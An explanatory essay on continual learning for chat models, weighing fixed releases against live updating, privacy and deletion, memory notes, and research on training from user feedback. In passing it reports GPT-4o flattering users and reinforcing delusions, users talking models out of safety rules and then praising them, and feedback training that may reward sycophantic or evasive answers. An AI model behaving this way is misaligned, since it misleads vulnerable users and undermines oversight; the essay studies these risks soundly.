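People who use the ChatGPT app have much less control over which model they use than developers do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the app's menu. Users protested, some because the new model disrupted their routines and others because they missed GPT-4o's warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The protest shows that some people notice a change of model and mind a great deal. It doesn't show how many, since indifferent users had no reason to complain. It also came after OpenAI replaced one model with a very different one overnight. A model that changed slightly every day might attract no protest, either because people were content or because they couldn't tell it had changed.

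The old model was also worse in some ways. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, in 14 conversations of 20 turns with each version of ChatGPT. Two human graders marked replies for faults such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o's score for these faults was three times GPT-5's. The graders agreed only moderately, but the difference was large. Some of what users wanted back may have been bad for them, and keeping a model fixed also preserves its faults.

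### Can a learning model exist beside fixed ones?

One objection to the reliability argument is that a company could offer both fixed and continuously updated models. An insurer could stay on a fixed snapshot while other customers chose a model that learned from use. Companies already sell fixed versions alongside versions that change over time. For example, OpenAI offered dated snapshots of GPT-4o along with chatgpt-4o-latest, for which it lists no dated versions.

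This reply largely succeeds for developers, because reliability is a reason to offer a fixed version but not to forbid a learning one. It works less well for the chat app, where most people use the default model. The company could let them choose, but it would have to keep more models running, and many people would never look at the setting. The learning model could still harm someone, and the company would then have to explain why.

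### Tracing a harmful answer

Suppose a chat model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in March, and the patient's family complains in June. If the company uses fixed releases and keeps records, it can find out which version gave the answer. Its engineers can test that version and the previous one by asking each the same question many times. If only the newer version makes the mistake, they can look at what changed between the two, and the company can identify who approved the release.

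The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that live learning makes it harder to investigate what caused a harm. The cause might lie in the original training, in what the model learned from users, or in an interaction between the two, but liability rules tend to assume that someone can point to a decision. The Initiative also asks when a constantly changing model becomes a new version, since a cutoff of one million conversations would be as arbitrary as one of ten million.

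The number of versions alone would not stop engineers from finding the one that introduced a problem. A company that produced a checkpoint every five hours, the pace of Cursor's Composer, would have about 1,750 after a year, compared with the five major updates that GPT-4o received in its first year. If the company saved them all, engineers could test the middle one, rule out half, and repeat. They would find the checkpoint that introduced the problem in about 11 rounds.

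That search works only if the fault appeared suddenly and stayed. A gradual change is much harder to trace. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) imagines a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks how anyone would know the rise was real, since models vary from run to run and the AI judges grading them make mistakes. Even with a perfect judge, telling those two rates apart would normally take about 4,000 answers from each version. If the rise were spread evenly over a month of five-hour updates, each of the 144 checkpoints would add about 0.003 percentage points. No practical test could detect a change that small, so the company could trace the fault only to the whole month of users' reactions.

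Fixed releases narrow the search for the cause of a failure, but an ordinary update combines many changes, so knowing which version failed doesn't reveal which change was responsible. The version name may not be enough to reproduce the answer, either. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API, although OpenAI offered that API version for testing how the chat model behaves. Investigators would also need the system prompt and a record of any other software around the model.

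Outsiders have even less information about model changes. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API name twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had completely reversed. Kaplan points out that OpenAI can redirect that name to an updated model. Without a fixed version or a public record of changes, the researchers could not establish whether new weights caused the reversal. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated version of the same GPT-5 chat model so that published research would stay reproducible.

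Dated release notes help users explain changes in a model's behavior. For example, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, so anyone who noticed a difference that week had a likely explanation, even though the model's name stayed the same. A company that updated its model continuously from user traffic could publish a note for every checkpoint, but it would have little to write, because no engineer would have chosen the change.

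The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learns while in use, which would let investigators later study how its behaviour changed. The logs would also be records of people's conversations, and the more complete they were, the longer a company would have to keep material that users might want deleted.

### What users have agreed to

Companies already have permission to train on many conversations, as with OpenAI's opt-out system for consumers. Anthropic used to leave ordinary consumer chats out of training. In August 2025 it changed its terms and asked people on its free and individual paid plans, but not business or API customers, to choose whether to allow training, with the setting on by default. It keeps the chats of those who allow training for up to five years, and normally keeps other people's for 30 days. Google's 2025 terms similarly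 allowed it to use consumer chats with Gemini unless the user turned off the relevant setting, and to use requests to the free version of its API but not the paid one.

A model updated continuously under terms like these would learn mostly from consumers. It would learn little from the businesses whose inner workings Patel wants models to encounter, unless those businesses agreed to share that information.

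Supporters of live learning could answer much of this objection by using data only from willing users, provided those users understood what they were agreeing to. But a user can consent only for herself. If she asks for advice about her sister's illness, the conversation also contains her sister's medical history.

The speed of updates also matters to consent. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but not out of training that has already started. If a company trains a new candidate every few weeks, a user may have time to change her mind, and the company has time to find and remove names and account numbers. With a five-hour loop, both would have only a few hours. Software could remove the personal details automatically, but people would have little time to check the results.

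### Why deletion does not reach the weights

A model can memorise some of the text it trains on. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning make the exact words of the training text more likely, so a model may learn to follow a person's name with their telephone number. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating a lot of text and looking for signs of memorisation. Some passages contained people's names and contact details.

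Learning from users' reactions probably carries less risk per conversation. In the method Cursor used for Tab, the user's text serves only as input, so training would make the model more likely to reveal a private detail mainly if the model had repeated that detail in a rewarded response. Self-distillation could be riskier because it deliberately moves what a model learned during a session into its weights, and the more the model learns from working with someone, the more private information about them it may retain.

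Once training has used a record, deleting the record does not undo the training. In simplified form, each update works like this:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + Δ(θₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

If a user deletes a chat that was used in a model's fifth update, the company can erase its stored copy, but the updated weights already reflect the chat, and the sixth update starts from those weights. The only sure remedy is to go back to the weights from the fourth update and train again without the chat. Engineers can block a known telephone number from appearing in replies, but the weights would still contain whatever the model had learned from the chat.

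Going back is expensive under either arrangement, but live learning makes it harder. The data for the sixth update is users' reactions to the fifth checkpoint, which the deleted chat helped shape. Without that chat, the model would have given some different answers and received different reactions. If the company repeated the later updates without the chat, some of their data would no longer be on-policy. It would have to accept an approximation or discard everything the model had learned since.

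Batch training raises the same privacy problem, only more slowly. A fixed model that memorises a telephone number keeps it for as long as the model is in service, which may be more than two years for a pinned version. In a live-learning model, later updates might overwrite the number, but nobody could count on that. Privacy is a reason to be careful about any training on conversations. It favours fixed releases only because they leave more time to remove private material beforehand, and fewer later updates to undo if some gets through.

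## The case that changing the weights is unnecessary

Some researchers think users lose very little when a model is frozen, which would make freezing easy to defend. In their view, a model can learn about a job by reading, software can save notes for next time, and a new release every couple of months can supply the rest. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who says that scaling up present systems will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". Anthropic's staff have made several different claims, although people often attribute a similar view to the company.

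### What Amodei and Douglas said

Researchers call a model's ability to keep learning after release "continual learning". Some use the term only for changes to the weights, and others use it for anything that has the same effect.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 that AI could transform the economy "even if we never solved continual learning". He said that ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could never absorb new information would be limited, but would still make a lot of breakthroughs. Amodei's claim is weaker than Lambert's, because a frozen model could be enormously useful and still be worse than one that learned.

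In the same interview, Amodei suggested the problem might be easier than it looked. Reasoning had also seemed like a fundamental obstacle until companies found that reinforcement learning could produce it. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning would go the same way. Transformer quoted him without the "maybe", and its article describes people wondering whether Anthropic knew something other researchers didn't.

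Amodei separated the two claims more clearly in a February 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that existing training and learning within the context "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure and thought there might be gaps. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. But one solution he mentioned was a longer context. If that worked, Anthropic could say it had solved continual learning without changing the weights of a model in service.

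In another interview that month, Amodei said he doubted that continual learning was needed and wondered whether leaving it out might be a way to make AI systems safe. He did not present this as Anthropic's policy.

Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has mostly talked about when continual learning will arrive. In May 2025 he told Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that he would prefer models to learn on the job and expected this to begin within a year or two. He left open whether notes in the context would be "totally sufficient" or the weights would have to change for each use. He later predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Neither statement means that continual learning is unnecessary. In August 2026, Patel still wrote that it had yet to arrive.

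### Learning by reading

A model can pick up a pattern from its context and apply it at once, which researchers call in-context learning. Amodei remembers giving an early OpenAI model a list of house sizes and prices and getting back a rough price for the next house. The model had never seen that list or been trained to value houses.

The part of the model responsible for this is called attention. As the model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a key, which helps later tokens find it, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. To predict the next token, the layer computes a query, compares it with all the keys so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

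output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value for token i, and d is the number of entries in each key. The better a key matches the query, the larger its share aᵢ of the average. The model's weights determine how it computes queries, keys and values, and these weights stay the same throughout the conversation. The keys and values also depend on the text, so a new example in the conversation can change the answer. Software stores the keys and values in the KV cache. Once the software deletes the cache, no trace of the conversation remains unless somebody saved the text.

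Amodei's best evidence that this is enough comes from programming. A new employee might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context. He says that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the work. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and much of that is not written down. Amodei answered that a model could study previous interviews and the history of edits, read what viewers said, and question Patel and his staff. He admitted that models would first have to become more reliable at using a computer.

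Patel also distrusted reports from satisfied programmers. He cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. The study involved older models and did not test whether on-the-job learning would have helped, but it is a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as a measure of productivity.

Context size is another limit. According to Transformer, several companies offer contexts of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens can hold about 25 novels. Patel estimates that video takes around a million tokens an hour. Six months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,040 hours. A full video record of what one of his editors saw in that time would fill a two-million-token context about 500 times, so the model would have to work from a selection.

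Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem. He sees no reason why a context couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. But users report that models use very long contexts less well. Amodei says this may be because a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it offers customers, and that training on longer ones might be harder.

### Keeping notes

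Notes let a model continue when the context is full or the conversation is over. In a long session, the model can summarize its work so far and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on these methods, points out that a memory feature does much the same thing between sessions. In both cases, the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need.

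A model also has to use notes only when they are relevant. The essay reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treats notes at the start of its context as important even when they have nothing to do with the request. Given a note about apples, it always worked apples into its response, while Claude ignored the note. The essay predicts that notes will become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027 as companies train models to handle them.

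Notes can outlast the model that wrote them, since its replacement can read the same text. If a company instead taught the old model about a customer by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones, it would have to train another for the new model.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel doubts that notes can ever convey a skill. He imagines a queue of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next. However long the queue, he argues, no student will be able to play well at the first attempt. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* takes the opposing argument seriously and compares learning with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying the flapping of wings, and large contexts and good retrieval may likewise achieve what learning does without copying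 the brain.

The saxophone comparison understates how useful notes are. A chat model has already practised writing, programming and much else in training, so it often resembles an experienced musician joining a new band. She needs to know which songs the band plays and how fast, and she can learn that from notes. Patel's argument applies better to skills that a model lacks altogether. The dispute therefore depends on how much of learning a job consists of new skill rather than facts and preferences, and neither analogy provides an estimate of that.

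### Patel's storage calculation

Patel also argues that learning in context uses too much memory. In a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compares two figures for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights.

During training, the model processed 15 trillion tokens. Each weight takes 16 bits, so the storage available per training token was:

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

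When the model is in use, its KV cache grows by 320 KB for every token it reads. Each of the model's 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. The total is 327,680 bytes, or about 2.6 million bits, which is about 35 million times the figure for training.

At that rate, a context of a million tokens would need about 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB the weights occupy. Thousands of users can share one copy of the weights, but each long conversation needs its own cache. A context of 100 million words would take at least 33 terabytes. Llama 3 is an old design, and Patel accepts that engineers have ways to compact the cache, but Amodei's engineering problem is still expensive to solve.

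The ratio does not measure how much the model learns. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The model computes the other 2.6 million bits from the text, and can compute them again whenever it rereads the original. A company can therefore store a customer's notes very cheaply as text and pay for the cache only while the model is using them.

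The figure for training is also an average. A model may memorise a sentence that appeared thousands of times and retain nothing recognisable of one that appeared once. The average also doesn't limit what a later update could teach, since an update based on one week's work could change any of the 70 billion weights.

Patel thinks that storing less can be an advantage, because compression forces a learner to keep general lessons and drop the details. That would help an editor develop judgement, but a model that needs the exact wording of clause 14 in a contract does better with the contract in its context. Patel also acknowledges that in-context learning needs far fewer examples than training does. So the calculation is a reason not to keep everything in context, but it doesn't show which method would do a particular job better.

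### Evidence from tests

Researchers could directly test whether changing the weights is necessary by giving two copies of one model the same month of office records. One copy would work from the records and its own notes, while engineers would train the other on the records. Both would then attempt new tasks from the same office, and the researchers would compare how many tasks each completed and how much computation each used. Neither Amodei nor Patel cited such a test when they discussed the question in February 2026.

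Google researchers built a prototype called Hope, in which some parts change quickly in response to the text and others change slowly or hardly at all. IBM reports that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most chat models, and scored higher on common-sense questions. Hope and Titans, the earlier Google design with a self-updating memory, also beat two rival designs at finding a fact hidden in a long text.

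These results suggest that a model may benefit from a memory that changes as it reads. But the tests compared different network designs, so they don't show whether an ordinary chat model would learn more from training than from notes. Finding a hidden fact is also much easier than learning an editor's taste. IBM's Goodhart added that the results did not solve the problem of models forgetting what they learned earlier.

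### Replacing the model often

Frequent releases do change the weights that users meet, so they support a narrower claim, that a company needn't change them live. Anthropic's Opus models show how short the intervals have become:

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
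| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5, after versions 4.7 and 4.8 | 24 July 2026 | 169, or about 56 per release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

The intervals averaged 70 days over the whole period, with the first three averaging 86 days and the last four 57. Even the shorter intervals are very long compared with Cursor's five-hour cycle, which could have run 288 times between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

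A user's correction may also take longer to reach a release than these intervals suggest. If a company releases a model every T days and stops collecting training data L days before each release, a correction waits L + T/2 days on average. For example, with 60 days between releases and a 30-day cutoff, the wait would average 60 days and could reach 90. Preparation can take much longer than 30 days. Patel notes that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally since February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. A company can still release a model every two months by preparing several at once, but each may be trained on fairly old data.

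Users also cannot rely on new models continuing to arrive at the same pace. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block commercial releases they consider too risky. During a long pause, chat models would have to rely more on notes and documents for new information.

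Even rapid releases mainly teach a model what is useful to many customers. They are unlikely to teach it how one insurer's claims department works, particularly if the insurer has kept its data out of training. Notes can cover whatever the staff can write down. Live learning could add most by teaching the model the know-how they can't write down, but Patel concedes that nobody has yet shown a model learning different things for different users this way.

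## What a user's reaction says about an answer

For live learning to teach a model what people can't write down, the model has to infer it from their reactions. This is easier for Cursor's Tab, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. People ask a chat model for wedding speeches, tax advice and second opinions on a quarrel, and no single click shows whether the answer was good.

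A program that learns a game gets a clear reward when it wins. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked what the equivalent would be for summarising an article, telling a joke or answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software. He called the reward model that companies relied on "just a vibe check", because it scores what looks good to people, which may not be what solves their problem. In the same remarks, which Willison reproduced on his blog, Karpathy said that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning at scale on open-ended requests.

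One of his examples, rewriting Java code in Python, has since become easier to judge because software can run the result. No such test exists for jokes, so a company that wants to reward good ones still depends on how people react.

### Ratings, comments and silence

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback, which people give on purpose. Rating an answer does little for the person who rates it, so most people have no strong reason to do it, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 users are programmers, who rate one answer in 10, while everyone else rates one in 100. If each user receives one answer, the company can expect 10 ratings from the programmers and 9 from the other 900 users, so a tenth of the users would supply more than half the ratings. The company could give more weight to ratings from underrepresented groups, but only if it knew which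 groups were underrepresented. It may know which users write code, but people who rate answers only when annoyed are a group it probably can't identify.

A rating also doesn't show why the user gave it. A thumbs-down on a letter to a landlord could mean that the letter gets the law wrong, that it sounds too stiff, or that the tenant dislikes what the law says. Written comments contain more information, but ordinary reinforcement learning reduces them to a number. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two hypothetical comments, one calling a response correct but redundant and the other calling a response compact but full of typos. Both might become a reward of 0.8, although the faults need different fixes. Other comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", are hard to turn into a number at all.

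Implicit feedback is what people reveal about an answer without meaning to rate it. It is much more plentiful than explicit ratings, but harder to interpret. A user who asks how to bleed a radiator and never writes back may have succeeded, or may have given up and called a plumber. If another user replies "make it shorter", she may be pointing out a fault, or may have realised only on reading the answer that she wanted a short one.

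Many users can't judge the answer they receive. A person who needs a letter in Korean but doesn't read Korean may be pleased that the translation arrived quickly and looks tidy, without knowing that it addresses her customer rudely. She can't correct it either. In programming, users often correct a bad suggestion, which leaves a better version to train on. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Tencent code-completion model on such corrections and raised its acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%.

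### What a complaint is worth

An invented example shows how much a company can learn from a complaint. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are bad, and users complain about 30% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Complaint | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Good answers | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An answer that draws a complaint has a 60% chance of being bad (60/100), and one that draws no complaint has about a 16% chance (140/900). A complaint is therefore strong evidence that an answer is bad, since it triples the original 20% chance. But if a company penalised every answer that drew a complaint, 40% of the penalised answers would be good. Silence is very weak evidence that an answer is good, because it lowers the chance of a bad answer by only about four percentage points, and 70% of bad answers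 draw no complaint.

With enough traffic, a company can average out much of this noise, as Cursor does. If each complaint subtracts one point, bad answers lose 0.30 points on average and good ones 0.05, so training still favors good answers.

Averaging reactions stops working when users can't see the fault. Suppose half of the 200 bad answers have a visible fault and draw complaints 55% of the time. The other half have a hidden fault and draw complaints 5% of the time, the same rate as good answers. The overall complaint rate for bad answers is still 30%. Now suppose training turns every answer with a visible fault into a good one. The model then gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and users complain about 5% of each. An answer now has a 10% chance of being bad whether or not the user complains, so collecting more reactions won't help the company learn which answers are wrong. If users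 prefer a flattering mistake to an unwelcome truth, more data makes the training worse by encouraging sycophancy.

### What people write in real chats

The percentages in that example are invented. To measure real ones, someone would have to check answers that users accepted without comment. Researchers have instead studied what users write when they do reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) concluded in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that such feedback is a good way to understand users but a noisy signal for training.

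The researchers used two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare anonymous models, so many of its users were testing the models rather than getting work done. WildChat is closer to everyday use. It comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, explaining how to correct it, or asking for something the answer had left out.

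More than half of users' messages in the later turns contained feedback, though praise was rare. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations and did not always agree. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for which kind.

Continuous updating would need software to do this labelling. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the feedback in these conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A current model would probably do better, but it would still have to interpret messages that careful human readers disagree about.

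Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In samples of 1,000 requests, the researchers found that those leading to praise were slightly more toxic, on an automatic scale, than requests chosen at random. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality. Many came from people who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it when it gave in. A company that rewarded its model for all praise would reward some of those answers too. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better than average, perhaps because people were thanking the model for good answers to difficult questions.

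Liu and colleagues also tested whether the feedback could improve a model. They trained Vicuna and Mistral, two models with 7 billion weights each, on 20,000 conversations per experiment. In one version, training made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for Vicuna and Mistral to copy, either with or without the user's complaint in its input. The results below are for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder ones. Higher scores are better on both.

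| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints only | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

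New answers to random requests also helped, which means that much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. With the complaint included, both models scored higher on the short questions and lower on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow plain instructions less closely.

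### Good feedback or bad judges?

The results may be disappointing partly because of how researchers measure improvement. Liu and colleagues had a reward model directly compare new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the user's complaint. On the LMSYS chats, the answers written with the complaint won only 48% of the time, and only 19% when the reward model couldn't see the complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lay in the reward model.

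Researchers planted errors in good answers so that they knew what a correction should contain. For example, they removed a condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's comment on the error. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

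A further test measured how much the detail in a comment matters. On a smaller sample, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors without help, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. A thumbs-down conveys roughly as much as "something is wrong", which produced about a third of the improvement that a full correction did.

The researchers repeated the main test on 1,000 comments from real chats. The large model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% with the comment, and the small one's from 26% to 53%. When only the revision written with the comment solved the problem, an AI judge comparing it with the other revision chose correctly in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge tended to choose improvements in style, and it did worst on problems that models struggled to fix by themselves. A company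 that used such a judge to test live updates might therefore reject the ones from which its model had learned the most.

The results from real chats are weaker evidence than those from planted errors. Another AI judge decided whether a revision had solved the problem by checking whether it addressed the user's comment, which favours the version written with the comment even when the user was mistaken. Human checks agreed well with this judge on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real comments (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also changed only individual answers and did not train a model on any of the feedback.

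The plan was to have people compare the revisions, but a small trial showed that this was too hard. The answers were long and covered too many subjects, even for a group of annotators that included a specialist in code and mathematics. Ordinary users, who read an answer once and move on, are unlikely to do better.

A correct complaint about an answer may not apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may still want meat. An AI model judged that 47.9% of the complaints in real chats should apply to every user who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the verdicts in a sample. These figures suggest that differences in what users want affect about half of all complaints, though how to handle those differences is a separate problem.

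### Reading the reply instead of scoring it

The best answer to these difficulties is to stop turning a user's words into a score. A chat model can usually understand "that's the wrong year" and correct itself within the conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a paper from March 2026, use this ability to train the model. Their method is a form of self-distillation in which the user's next message serves as the hint. When the user answers the model's response, y, with another message, o, software adds o to the conversation so far, x, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. The same model then rescores each token of y in hindsight, and training encourages the tokens with positive scores and discourages those with negative ones. The score for each token yᵢ is:

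Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log P(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 before reading the objection and 0.03 after. The comma's score is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.75, its score is about +0.07. Training then discourages the model from continuing after "YES" but barely affects the answer itself. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole response, including the correct "YES".

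The method also works when the user's next message isn't feedback. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the scores were close to zero throughout, because the question gave the model no reason to change the email.

The method's weakness is that the model judges its own answers. Suppose a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54. If the model sticks to 56, training changes little. If it tends to give in to pressure, it will assign 56 a lower probability after reading the user's reply, and training would teach it the user's mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from hostile feedback, and that learning from follow-up messages may encourage evasive or misleading answers. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets user messages.

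They tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Training used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations with signs of feedback, and in a separate run 14,000 chosen from WildChat at random. Qwen3-8B's scores changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After selected chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
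| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, and smaller without the selection, but training on raw chats did not ruin the model. The 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, and lost about a point on maths and coding. Older OpenAI models had written all the responses in these logs, so the data was not on-policy. The experiment shows that people's replies can be useful in batch training, but not that a model can learn continuously from its own users.

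### Turning experience into lessons

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) does test repeated rounds of learning. A model attempts a set of tasks, then reads the records of what happened and writes down general lessons. Self-distillation moves those lessons into its weights, so it no longer needs to read them. The improved model attempts more tasks, and the cycle starts again.

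The tasks were two small text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, it must cross a three-by-three grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, it must push a box to a target. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and their results improved over successive rounds. The smallest model's responses also became shorter, falling to about 70% of their original length by the third round.

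The written lessons helped much more than raw records of earlier games. A 4-billion-weight model solved 7.5% of the Sokoban puzzles without any experience, 7.8% after training with the raw records, and 21.4% after training with the lessons. A model also learned better from its own experience than from a stronger model's. The 1.7-billion-weight model reached 31.1% on Frozen Lake after training with its own lessons, compared with 22.7% after training with lessons from a model more than twice its size.

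These results also bear on whether notes can replace training. With the lessons in its context and no training, the Sokoban model solved 18.2% of the puzzles, compared with 21.4% after training. For the smallest model on Frozen Lake, the figures were 23.8% and 31.1%. Training did better both times, but the model wrote its lessons from at most 50 games, whereas each round of training used at least 1,280 more.

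However, the games provide little evidence about ambiguous reactions. After each move, the software reported whether the player had hit a wall, fallen into a hole or reached the goal, whereas chat users rarely give such clear feedback.

### Limiting where a lesson applies

A message from a real user often mixes several kinds of feedback. Suppose someone asks for a 100-word explanation of interest rates in Britain and gets 200 words. She replies that it is too long, that the Bank of England, not the Treasury, sets the rate, that a comparison with a thermostat would be nice, and that she also needs a poem about autumn. The self-distillation method designed by Kleine Buening and colleagues would use the whole message as one hint, so the model might learn to put thermostats into explanations for people who never asked for them.

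Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, published in August, split the message up before training. For each part, the model asks whether an answer could ignore it and still fully satisfy the original request:

| Label | Test | In the example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every valid answer must satisfy it | The length and the Bank of England | Changes the model's default behaviour |
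| Spec | Some valid answers satisfy it and others don't | The thermostat | Teaches the model when to offer a refinement |
| Null | It gives no reliable direction for this request | The poem | None |

The software then trains two adapters on top of a frozen model. The Generalist learns from the Fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The Specialist learns from the Specs. It takes each new request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or lists what to add. If there is something to add, the Generalist revises the answer once. The frozen model does the sorting, so a false correction can still become a Fix if the model accepts it.

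Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the parts of feedback from real chats as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. By these labels, only about a fifth of the feedback justified changing how the model answered everyone.

Training used 15,000 pieces of feedback from WildFB, another collection derived from WildChat. The larger of the two models, Ministral3-14B, has 14 billion weights. Its score for following exact instructions rose from about 65.9% to 69.7%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval from about 63.8% to 66.4%, while its score on knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. When the researchers removed the examples that taught the Specialist to leave an answer alone, the instruction score fell to 57.6%, well below where it had started, so a model that learns from feedback evidently also has to learn when not to apply it.

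### Real users and simulated ones

None of these three methods has been tested by training a chat model on real people's reactions and then collecting those people's reactions to the new version. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), an earlier paper on learning from users' comments, also reported gains from a fixed dataset and left continual updating to future work.

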